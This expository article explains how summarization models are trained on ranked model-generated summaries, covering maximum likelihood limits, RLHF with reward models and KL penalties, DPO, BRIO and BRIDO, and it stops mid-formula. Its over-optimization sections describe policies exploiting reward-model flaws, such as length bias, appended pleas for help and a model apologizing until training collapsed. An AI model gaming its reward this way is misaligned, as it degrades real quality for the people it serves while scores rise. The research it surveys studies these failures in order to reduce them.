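# Training summarization models on ranked sets of model-generated summaries

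## Why a summarization model might learn from its own output

Automatic summarization produces a shorter version of a document that keeps its main content. An extractive system copies sentences from the document, while an abstractive system writes new ones. To build an abstractive system, developers usually start with a language model pretrained on large amounts of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further, on documents paired with human-written summaries, called reference summaries.

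Fine-tuning normally means maximum likelihood training. The model processes a document $D$ and, at each position in the reference summary, assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training raises the probability of the token that the reference actually has there. For a reference of $l$ tokens $s^*_1, \dots, s^*_l$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{l} \log p_\theta(s^*_t \mid D, s^*_{<t})$$

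where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $s^*_{<t}$ for the reference tokens before position $t$. A reference token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

The same documents can also be used to train a model on rankings. A language model writes several summaries of each document, called candidates, which are then ranked from better to worse. The model could already produce the candidates, so the new information comes from the ranking. A single reference summary provides very little information about how summaries compare in quality.

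### What one reference leaves out

Maximum likelihood training aims to put all the probability on the reference summary. Liu et al. (2022) point out in *BRIO* that a model with zero loss would give zero probability to every other summary of the document, however good. Real models never reach zero loss, and they spread some probability over other plausible summaries. But the loss never compares two imperfect summaries, so it doesn't directly teach the model which of them should be more probable. Label smoothing, a common adjustment, moves a little of the target probability onto the other tokens, but it gives each the same amount, so it doesn't rank them either.

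Liu and colleagues measured how well a model ranks summaries without being trained to. They generated candidate summaries with BART, a pretrained model fine-tuned on news articles, and scored them with ROUGE, which measures the overlap between a summary and its reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order. For each article they kept the best and worst candidates, which had average ROUGE-1 scores of 54.0 and 33.5. ROUGE is a crude measure of quality, but a gap that wide should be easy to detect. BART gave the better candidate a higher probability only 54.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

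Most datasets have only one human summary per document. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) note in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* that if each document had many, the model could learn sensible probabilities from their relative frequencies.

The loss also doesn't depend on how much an error matters. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) contrasts making up a fact with choosing a different synonym. If the reference begins "Police arrested two men", the loss penalizes the model as much for putting probability on "detained" instead of "arrested" as for putting the same probability on "three" instead of "two".

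Maximum likelihood training also pushes the model towards every reference summary, including bad ones, and the large news datasets contain many bad ones because their builders harvested them from websites. CNN/DailyMail uses the bullet-point highlights that accompanied articles on the two outlets' sites. XSum pairs 226,711 BBC articles with their introductory sentences, which were written to open the stories rather than to stand in for the text below. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, a 2025 paper, cites a finding that 54% of XSum references miss key information.

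 *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* traces poor references in many other datasets to shortcuts of the same kind.

Harvested references also contain information that the article does not. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to check 500 XSum references against their articles, and 76.9% contained unsupported content. Much of this content was probably true, since a journalist who knows the story can add a date or a first name. The paper's four models, trained on XSum, added unsupported content about as often (73% to 79% of summaries), but they lacked the journalist's knowledge, and over 90% of the details they brought in from outside the article were wrong. References are not the whole cause, because the models also garbled facts from the article in 17% to 20% of summaries, compared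 with 7% of references.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) provides cleaner evidence that bad references do harm. Its annotators rated faithfulness, the degree to which the article supports the summary, and gave XSum references 0.37 out of 1. A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions scored 0.97 with no examples, but only 0.77 with five XSum references in its prompt. Its coherence rating rose from 4.41 to 4.83 out of 5, so the examples did teach it something about style.

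People can still write good summaries. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) found that a carefully made set of human summaries was far more accurate than the references in XL-Sum, another web-scraped dataset.

### Generating from the model's own words

During training, the model predicts each token after a correct reference prefix, $s^*_{<t}$. In use, there is no reference, so the model predicts each token after the tokens it has already generated. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) calls this mismatch exposure bias. One odd word gives the model a prefix it never saw in training, which makes the next error more likely, and errors can accumulate.

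An early remedy mixed the model's own words into the training prefixes but kept the reference tokens as targets. Ranzato and colleagues show why this fails. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk", the target for the next word is "walk" again. Once a summary departs from the reference, the reference no longer supplies a sensible next word. A score for the whole summary still works. For summarization, they trained the model on its own samples with ROUGE-2 as the reward.

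It is less clear how much exposure bias matters. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) tested a language model trained by maximum likelihood on Wikipedia text, giving it prefixes of length 100 with the words shuffled. If errors compounded, the continuations should have been badly distorted, but the model still wrote fairly good text. This was a qualitative test of open-ended writing, so it does not settle the question for summaries. Even a model with no exposure bias would have had no training in comparing summaries, so the case for training on candidate summaries does not depend on exposure bias.

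Generating several candidate summaries from one model requires a decoding method, a procedure for turning next-token probabilities into text. One such method, beam search, extends each of the $B$ most probable partial summaries with every possible next token, then keeps the $B$ most probable results. With $B = 4$ and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it scores 200,000 extensions at each step and keeps four. Those it keeps tend to be extensions of the same earlier partial summary, so the finished candidates are often near-duplicates.

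Beam search also shows that a model's probabilities can rank summaries poorly. A wider beam generally finds more probable summaries, but Zhao and colleagues cite several studies in which output got worse once the beam grew past a certain width.

*Diverse Beam Search* (Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) divides the beam into groups to produce more varied outputs, for example six beams into three groups of two. The first group runs as usual. In each later group, a term added to the log-probabilities rewards differences from the earlier groups. In the simplest version, a token's score drops for each earlier group that chose it at the same step. A weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of this term, and too high a value produces ungrammatical text.

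Nucleus sampling draws tokens at random instead, so repeated runs give different candidates. Drawing from the full vocabulary works badly because tens of thousands of unlikely tokens together carry too much probability. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, therefore keep only the smallest set of tokens $V^{(p)}$ whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold $p$:

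$$\sum_{x \in V^{(p)}} P(x \mid x_{1:i-1}) \ge p$$

If four tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 and $p$ is 0.9, the method keeps the first three, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and draws one token. A separate setting, temperature, sharpens or flattens the distribution. Low values give safer and less varied text.

### Who wrote the candidates and what ranked them

The decoding method settles where candidates come from. It does not settle which are good. An invented example helps to keep the two apart. Take this document:

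The Harwick ferry will stop running on Monday for engine repairs. The council expects it back on Friday. Until then a free bus will carry passengers over the bridge.

Its reference, in the style of a harvested news summary, is "Passengers face a week of detours as the 40-year-old Harwick ferry goes in for repairs." The ferry's age appears nowhere in the document. A model writes four candidates:

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 against the reference | Average ROUGE-1 against the other candidates |
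|---|---|---|
| A. The Harwick ferry stops on Monday for repairs, with a free bus until its expected return on Friday. | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| B. The Harwick ferry will stop running on Monday for engine repairs. | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| C. Passengers face a month of detours as the 30-year-old Harwick ferry goes in for repairs. | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| D. The Harwick ferry will close for good on Monday. | 0.33 | 0.49 |

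Most readers would pick A. C scores far higher on overlap with the reference, although it gets the length of the closure wrong and makes up an age. Using a different ranker changes what the model learns from the same candidates.

Ranking summaries by their overlap with a reference, or by any other measure of similarity to it, requires a human-written summary for every document. The original version of sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), the method of Zhao and colleagues, therefore needed references even though a model wrote its candidates, because it ranked them by their similarity to the reference in the model's internal representations.

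People can rank summaries without a reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues showed labelers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. Each judgment gives a preference pair. Labelers preferred summaries from models trained on these judgments to the human-written references. Because human judgments are slow to collect, researchers often use preference pairs to train a reward model, which gives any single summary a score. In the standard setup, the difference between two summaries' scores determines the predicted probability that a person would prefer one to the other.

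An entailment model estimates whether one text follows from another, in this case whether the document supports the summary. Maynez and colleagues found that entailment scores on XSum correlated at 0.43 with human judgments of faithfulness, compared with 0.20 for ROUGE-1. They then used the entailment model to choose among four systems' summaries of each article. The share of faithful summaries rose to 31.5%, from 26.9% for the best single system, while ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9. In the ferry example, summary B is the document's first sentence, so the document fully supports it, but it leaves out the bus and the return date. A model trained hard on entailment alone could learn to copy opening sentences, a form of over-optimization in which the score rises while real quality falls.

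A language model can also rank the summaries, given instructions that describe a good one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) mentions earlier work of this kind on safety, in which humans contributed a written rubric.

Ranking the candidates by how much they agree with each other requires no outside judge. A detail that only one candidate contains is suspect, so this method ranks C last in the table. But it also ranks D, which is false, above A, because D shares so many words with B. It would likewise miss errors that several candidates share.

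### RLHF, calibration and DPO

Three families of methods train models on such rankings. One of them, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model to pairs of summaries in which people preferred one to the other, then trains the summarization model, called the policy, to write summaries that the reward model scores highly. A penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned model keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

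Sequence likelihood calibration takes candidates already in order and continues training until the better ones have higher probability than the worse ones.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It treats $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ as the reward for summary $y$ of document $x$, and adjusts the policy $\pi_\theta$ so that the preferred summary in each pair gets the higher reward. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how far the policy may move from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the fine-tuned model. DPO papers call $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, a term unrelated to reference summaries.

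"Calibration" has an older and more common meaning in machine learning, a match between stated confidence and accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a calibrated classifier that makes 100 predictions at 0.8 confidence and gets 80 of them right. Sequence likelihood calibration requires only that better summaries get higher probabilities. A model that gives a good summary a probability of one in a billion and a bad one a probability of one in a trillion has ranked them correctly, though neither number estimates how likely the summary is to be accurate.

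## OpenAI's Reddit experiment with human comparisons

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI ran an experiment with Reddit posts, and much of the later work on RLHF for summarization builds on it. Researchers had already trained summarization models on human judgments in two 2019 papers, and problems in one of them shaped the design of the Reddit experiment.

### Two forerunners

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) wanted to replace ROUGE as the reward in reinforcement learning. They used an existing set of human ratings for 2,500 summaries of 500 CNN/DailyMail articles. Each article had one reference summary and four from different summarization systems. ROUGE-1 correlated with the ratings at only about 0.3, and of the summaries it picked out as good, people considered only 39% good.

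They then trained a neural network to score a summary using only the document and the summary. One version of the loss trained the network to reproduce the ratings. Another trained it to match people's judgments of which of two summaries of an article was better, and this worked slightly better (its scores had a correlation of 0.51 with the ratings, against 0.49). They used the learned score as the reward for training an existing summarizer. Its ROUGE-1 fell from 40.9 to 39.2, but readers rated its summary higher for 75% of articles, against 15% for the version trained on ROUGE. The test used only 20 articles and three readers, and the reward trained only the part of the system that selects sentences, not the part that rephrases them.

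Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had people judge the output of a summarization model during its training. They started from GPT-2, a pretrained model with 774 million parameters. Labelers saw four summaries of a Reddit post or news article and picked the best one. The researchers kept collecting judgments and retraining the reward model while the summarization model was learning. After 60,000 judgments, labelers preferred the summarization model's output to the reference summaries 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% of the time on news.

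The researchers found these numbers worrying because the policy had mostly learned to copy. It lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Labelers preferred lead-3, a baseline that takes the first three sentences of the source, to the policy's summaries 55% of the time on Reddit and 60% on news.

Copied sentences do at least tend to be true. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, 26 of the policy's were accurate, compared with 8 from a model fine-tuned on references. But they had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and had said nothing about copying, and they suspected that some labelers simply looked for copied text because it was quick. Agreement on the Reddit summaries was also low. An author and a labeler picked the same summary out of four 38% of the time, when chance would give 25% and two authors agreed 61% of the time.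 (These rates come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 46% for authors and labelers, which the appendix lists as the rate between two labelers.)

### Collecting the comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues kept the general method and changed how they gathered the data. Continuous collection had made quality hard to monitor, so they sent labelers large batches and retrained the models between batches. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the worst-performing labelers. Before reading a post, labelers wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post.

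They also trained only on Reddit, because lead-3 was so hard to beat on CNN/DailyMail. Their dataset, TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), pairs each post with a summary by the person who wrote it. They filtered about 3 million posts down to 123,169, with reference summaries between 24 and 48 tokens long. More than half came from a single forum about relationships.

The researchers used RLHF: they collected human comparisons of summaries, trained a reward model on those comparisons, and then trained a policy with reinforcement learning using the reward model. They could then send the new policy's summaries to labelers and repeat the cycle.

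Labelers compared summaries from the current policy, the fine-tuned models, the human references and various baselines. One frequent source was best-of-N sampling, which draws N summaries from a fine-tuned model and keeps the one with the highest reward model score. The researchers had no systematic plan for the mixture and chose what seemed best at the time. According to their appendix, the final reward models trained on about 64,700 comparisons. About 44% of these included a human reference, and about 23% included a sample from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. In about 41%, both summaries came from the same system. The reward model therefore learned from differences between human and machine summaries as well as differences among one model's candidates.

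The researchers released 64,832 comparisons, which others have since reused, including for SLiC-HF, a version of sequence likelihood calibration that learns from human preferences.

Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on pairs of summaries from a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters. Researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, and agreement by chance would be 50%. This was an improvement on the 2019 experiment, in which labelers agreed with the researchers far less often than the researchers agreed with one another. The researchers estimated that labelers' agreement with them was lower across the whole training set, at 73%, and about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs.

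### The reward model and the KL penalty

The reward model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, with an added output layer that produces a single number. Suppose a labeler preferred summary $y_w$ of post $x$ to summary $y_l$. Averaged over the dataset $D$ of such judgments, the loss is

$$\text{loss}(r_\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

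where $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the preferred summary scores 1.5 and the other 0.5, the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is 73% and the loss is 0.31. Had the labeler chosen the other summary, the loss would be 1.31. Only differences affect the loss, so the researchers were free to shift the scores after training, and they set the average score of the references to 0.

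The policy also starts as the fine-tuned model. It writes a complete summary and receives one reward at the end. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the token probabilities to make high-reward summaries more likely. The reward is

$$R(x, y) = r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi^{\text{RL}}$ is the policy, $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the fine-tuned model and $\beta$ was 0.05 in the main runs. Averaged over the policy's own summaries, the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, measured in units called nats, so researchers call the second term a KL penalty. If the policy makes a summary about 22,000 times as probable as the fine-tuned model does, the log ratio is 10 and the penalty is 0.5. Nothing in this step requires a reference, so the researchers could train the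 policy on 287,790 posts, including many whose own summaries they had filtered out.

The penalty discourages the policy from always writing in one way, since a summary that takes up nearly all the probability has a large log ratio. It also keeps the policy close to text that the reward model can score reliably. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without the penalty to continue stories in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the reward, and one continuation began "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Keeping only the part of the penalty that rewards varied output also produced gibberish, so staying close to text the reward model can score seems to matter more than variety.

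### What labelers preferred

The 1.3B policy's summaries beat the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a fine-tuned model ten times its size. The 6.7B policy won about 70% of the time, but its summaries were longer than the references, and longer summaries can cover more. Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for this with a logistic regression that predicted labelers' choices from the two systems' identities and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. They estimated that the 6.7B policy would still win about 65% of the time if the lengths were equal. Length explained about a third of its advantage over the fine-tuned model of the same size.

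Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7. They gave the 6.7B policy's summaries the top overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the references and 20% for the fine-tuned model. The policy improved most over the fine-tuned model in covering the post's important points. Copying does not explain the result this time, because the policy's summaries overlapped with the posts slightly less than the fine-tuned model's did (46% of word pairs, against 49%).

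The 6.7B policy also did well on CNN/DailyMail articles, without any training on news. Its average overall score was 5.25, just below the 5.40 of a model of the same size fine-tuned on reference summaries of news. Its summaries were little more than half as long as that model's. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) later reproduced the Reddit experiment with Pythia, a family of openly available models.

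The researchers acknowledge that they lacked an important baseline, a model fine-tuned on high-quality summaries that people were paid to write. For a fair test, the writers would have needed about as much time as the labelers spent comparing summaries, which was thousands of hours, and the researchers considered this too expensive. Their fine-tuned models learned instead from summaries that Reddit users had written under their own posts. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adding comparisons helps a lot when the reference summaries are collected this way, but it doesn't show whether an hour spent comparing summaries improves a model more than an hour spent writing them.

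### Ranking better summaries is harder

As the policy improved, some ways of ranking its summaries stopped working. Stiennon and colleagues took pairs of samples from a single model and measured how often different rankers agreed with a labeler about which was better:

| Ranker | Two samples from the 6.7B fine-tuned model | Two samples from the 6.7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 70.8% | 60.4% |
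| 6.7B reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Choosing the longer summary | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Log probability under the 6.7B fine-tuned model | 54.3% | 47.3% |

On the policy's samples, ROUGE did no better than chance and log probability did slightly worse. Choosing the longer summary worked better than either. The reward model also agreed with labelers less often, but the labelers agreed less with each other too, which suggests that many of these pairs were close in quality. (The 60.4% has a standard error of about six points.) Ranking a model's candidates by ROUGE or by its own probabilities may therefore help at first but become close to random once the model has improved.

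### Over-optimization

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how optimizing more heavily against the reward model affected summary quality. They used an earlier version of the reward model to train a series of policies with different KL penalties, and had labelers compare each policy's summaries with the references. A little optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, labelers preferred the summaries less often even though the reward model predicted further gains, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with labelers' preferences.

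The final 6.7B policy had a KL divergence of 14 nats from its fine-tuned model. A policy at 250 nats kept the rough gist of posts but wrote in a style that labelers had not asked for. It summarized a post about a broken fridge with "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended that summary, like many others, with "pls halp".

Tests of the final reward models found flaws that a policy could exploit. The researchers had labelers make small edits to improve summaries, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. When the edit shortened the summary, the 6.7B reward model preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. (An appendix table lists 66.0% and 76.2%.) When the edit lengthened the summary, the reward model preferred the edited version 89.2% of the time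 and people 88.6%. The reward model was therefore biased towards longer summaries, a problem that later studies examined in more detail.

The 1.3B reward model also tended to score a reference summary higher when "What should I do?" was added to the end, even on a forum where people told embarrassing stories and weren't asking for advice. The pleas for help in the over-optimized summaries may have a similar cause. But the reward models responded to more than surface features. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the 6.7B model scored the original higher 97% of the time.

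ROUGE was easier to over-optimize than any of the reward models. When the researchers used best-of-N sampling to select summaries with high ROUGE scores, their quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

### Measuring the curve

Human judgments are too expensive for mapping over-optimization in detail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labeled pairs of responses to general instructions, the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, and they then optimized policies against the proxies. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score $R$ followed different formulas for reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling:

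$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d) \qquad R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{BoN}} - \beta_{\text{BoN}}\, d)$$

In each formula, $\alpha$ controls the early gains and $\beta$ controls how quickly they turn into losses. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty coefficient above. Proxies with more parameters or more training data led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.

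If the proxy's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimizing it would partly select responses whose noise happened to be high. Quality would then rise more slowly than the score, but it would never fall. Since the gold score does fall along part of the curve, the proxy's errors must be more harmful than this, such as very high scores for unusual responses that are bad.

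Gao and colleagues also found that the KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, although they cautioned that the result could depend on their training settings.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, returned to the TL;DR task with a possible remedy. In their setup, the reward model learns from pairs written by the fine-tuned model $\pi^1$ but has to score summaries from a policy $\pi^i$ that writes less and less like it. More comparisons of the original kind won't fully solve this, because a reward model that can't match human preferences everywhere will fit them best where it has data. So they periodically retrained the reward model on the old comparisons, giving each pair a weight based on

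$$w = \frac{\pi^i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi^i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi^1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi^1(y_l \mid x)}$$

which is larger for pairs that the current policy is more likely to write. They also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the fine-tuned model. With a 1B Pythia model and a gold reward model as judge, the win rate against references rose from 62.9% under ordinary PPO to 73.6%, without new labels.

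It is unclear how much the weights contributed. In a single-run test, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of the time, changing only the KL penalty raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. To keep the weights stable, the researchers also raised them to the power 0.001, which flattens even a ratio of $e^{100}$ to about 1.1.

DPO can also over-optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that win rates for DPO and related methods, as judged by GPT-4, fit Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

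### How much optimization the data can support

More preference data should allow more optimization, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much more. In their theoretical model, the true quality of each possible response comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Comparisons carry information only about the responses that appear in them, and the best of $m$ random draws from a normal distribution beats the average by roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log m}$. The number of comparisons $M$ therefore limits the possible gain $\Delta$, as does the allowed KL divergence $K$:

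$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. In experiments with a 70B gold reward model and proxies of 0.6B to 4B parameters, gains closely followed this square-root pattern. The result implies that developers should let $K$ grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. It also implies that, if data is the limiting factor, doubling the comparisons from 64,000 to 128,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 3%.

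Researchers disagree about how much protection the KL penalty gives. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) explains that, in theory, the penalty can fail when extremely high scores are not rare enough. A policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average score by moving a tiny amount of probability onto them, which hardly changes the KL divergence. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found the penalty unnecessary with a reward model trained to give cautious scores, but without the penalty, a policy trained with an ordinary reward model could exploit that model's errors. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some developers now omit the penalty anyway.

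Over-optimization persists in newer models. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept apologizing until training collapsed. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), finds the same general pattern in RLHF, DPO and methods that only select among finished outputs. It cites evidence that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimization, though the gains shrink with each round.

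## BRIO and BRIDO, two ways to rank beam search candidates

OpenAI's Reddit experiment needed tens of thousands of human comparisons. Two years later, Liu and colleagues trained summarization models on ranked candidates without collecting any new judgments. Their method, BRIO, ranks a model's candidates by their ROUGE scores against the dataset's reference summaries. A later method, BRIDO, keeps most of BRIO's training procedure but ranks candidates largely by their similarity to one another.

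### A loss that compares candidates

BRIO is meant to fix BART's near-chance record (54.8%) at telling its best candidates from its worst. Instead of aiming to put all the probability on the reference, Liu and colleagues reserve part of it for the candidates and require better candidates to get more of it:

$$p(S_i \mid D) > p(S_j \mid D) \quad \text{whenever} \quad M(S_i) > M(S_j)$$

Here $M$ is any measure of quality, and the main experiments used ROUGE against the reference. Listing every possible summary of an article is impossible, so training applied the requirement to only 16 candidates per article, which the fine-tuned model generated with diverse beam search.

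A summary's probability falls with every token it adds, which puts long summaries at a disadvantage. BRIO therefore compares scores that adjust for length:

$$f(S) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{l} \log p_\theta(s_t \mid D, s_{<t})}{|S|^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the score is the average log probability per token. On CNN/DailyMail the researchers used $\alpha = 2$, which favors longer summaries. If two summaries both average −0.5 per token, one with 40 tokens scores −0.0125 and one with 60 tokens scores −0.0083.

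The next step is to number the candidates from best to worst by ROUGE and penalize every pair in which the better candidate doesn't lead by enough:

$$L_{\text{ctr}} = \sum_i \sum_{j>i} \max\big(0,\; f(S_j) - f(S_i) + (j-i)\lambda\big)$$

This is a contrastive loss, meaning it depends on how examples compare with each other. The required lead, or margin, grows with the difference in rank, and a pair that has its full margin adds nothing to the loss. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the value for CNN/DailyMail, the best candidate must lead the second by 0.001 and the sixteenth by 0.015. If the best scores −0.010 and the sixteenth −0.012, the lead is 0.002, so the pair adds the missing 0.013 to the loss.

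A model trained on this loss alone can no longer write summaries. The loss depends only on differences between candidates' scores, so it stays the same if all 16 scores drop by an equal amount. The model could rank the candidates perfectly while giving all of them less probability than a string of nonsense. That does no harm if the model only has to choose among finished summaries, but a model that writes has to pick each token from its whole vocabulary. BRIO therefore keeps the maximum likelihood loss, which holds up the probability of the reference's tokens, and adds the contrastive loss with a weight $\gamma$:

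$$L = L_{\text{MLE}} + \gamma L_{\text{ctr}}$$

The best weight on CNN/DailyMail was 100. ROUGE-1 was 46.01 with a weight of 1, 47.78 with 100 and 46.83 with 1,000.

### What ROUGE ranking changed

Liu and colleagues tested two versions. One trained on the contrastive loss alone and only selected among candidates that the original model had written. The other trained on the combined loss and wrote its own summaries. The original model was BART for CNN/DailyMail and for a set of New York Times articles, and PEGASUS, another pretrained summarization model, for XSum. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores:

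| Dataset | Original model | BRIO selecting candidates | BRIO writing summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 44.29 | 47.28 | 47.78 |
| XSum | 47.46 | 48.13 | 49.07 |
| New York Times | 55.78 | 55.98 | 57.75 |

The version that generates summaries did better on all three datasets than the version that only selects among candidates. On the New York Times articles, selection hardly helped, so most of the gain there came from changing the summaries the model generates.

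Some of what the model learns from the ranking must be simple, because it learned it from very little data. Training on just 100 CNN/DailyMail articles raised ROUGE-1 to 45.81, more than two-fifths of the full gain. A second round, in which the trained model generated new candidates and trained on their ranking, added only 0.23 points.

The new model was also much better at ranking candidates. When the researchers repeated the test with the best and worst candidates, it gave the better one a higher probability 79.63% of the time. This made wider beams useful for BRIO. As the beam grew from 4 to 100, its ROUGE-1 rose from 47.78 to 48.23, while BART's fell from 44.29 to 42.79. BART's wider search found more poor candidates with high probabilities, and BRIO's probabilities were better at keeping such candidates from being chosen.

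Ordering a full set of candidates is harder than separating the two extremes. Across 16 of its own candidates, the rank correlation between BRIO's scores and ROUGE-1 averaged 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match. The average for BART on its own candidates was 0.05. BRIO's 0.18 is slightly inflated because the length adjustment was chosen to give the highest correlation on separate validation data. BRIO's correlation was higher, at 0.28, on candidates written by PEGASUS.

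Training on whole summaries also improved calibration in the older sense, the match between confidence and accuracy. On CNN/DailyMail, BART's average confidence in its tokens was 74%, but only 37% of them were correct when judged against the reference. BRIO was still overconfident, but less so, with 67% average confidence and 43% accuracy.

Training on ranked candidates can remove noise that a model learned from maximum likelihood training. Of the 11,490 reference summaries in the CNN/DailyMail test set, 331 contain the phrase "click here", left over from links on the news sites. The phrase appeared in 96 of BART's summaries and in none of BRIO's. BRIO probably learned to avoid it because a candidate ending in "click here for more cycling news" gets a lower ROUGE score when the reference has no such line, and nearly all references lack one.

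### When the reference is the problem

ROUGE ranking can filter out "click here" because the phrase is rare and hard to predict, but it can't filter out faults that many references share. If references routinely add details that the article lacks, a candidate that adds similar details will tend to rank higher, as candidate C did in the ferry example.

Liu and colleagues checked whether BRIO was exploiting a quirk of ROUGE. They trained another version on rankings by BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words instead of their spelling. That version's ROUGE-1 rose almost as much, to 47.53, which is good evidence against a problem specific to ROUGE. But BERTScore also compares each candidate with the reference, so the test could not detect harm from a bad reference.

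In *BRIDO*, Lee, Goka and Ko (2025) looked for that harm by comparing summaries from the original models, summaries from BRIO and the reference summaries on two automatic measures of faithfulness. QAFactEval generates questions about the names and other entities in a summary, answers them from the article, and checks whether the answers match. G-Eval uses GPT-4 to rate the summary, including its consistency with the article on a scale from 1 to 5.

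On all four QAFactEval scores for both datasets, the original models came first, BRIO second and the references last. On CNN/DailyMail, one of these scores was 80.6 for BART, 65.9 for BRIO and 48.6 for the references. This is the pattern to expect if BRIO was learning the references' faults. On G-Eval, however, all three scored close together, with the original models slightly behind.

The disagreement may come partly from copying. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that QAFactEval gives higher scores to summaries that reuse the article's wording, and BART copies heavily. Liu and colleagues found that only 9% of the word pairs in BART's summaries were absent from the article, compared with 24% for BRIO and 49% for the references. Some of BRIO's apparent loss of faithfulness could therefore be rewording. But the references do have real faults, as human annotators found with XSum. Lee and colleagues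 give the example of opinion pieces whose references begin with the author's name, which isn't in the article text.

### Ranking by resemblance

BRIDO scores a candidate by its average ROUGE against the other candidates, with an optional contribution from the reference. For $N$ candidates $S_1, \dots, S_N$ and a reference $S^*$,

$$\text{Score}(S_i) = \frac{1}{N-1+w}\left(\sum_{j \ne i} R(S_i, S_j) + w\,R(S_i, S^*)\right)$$

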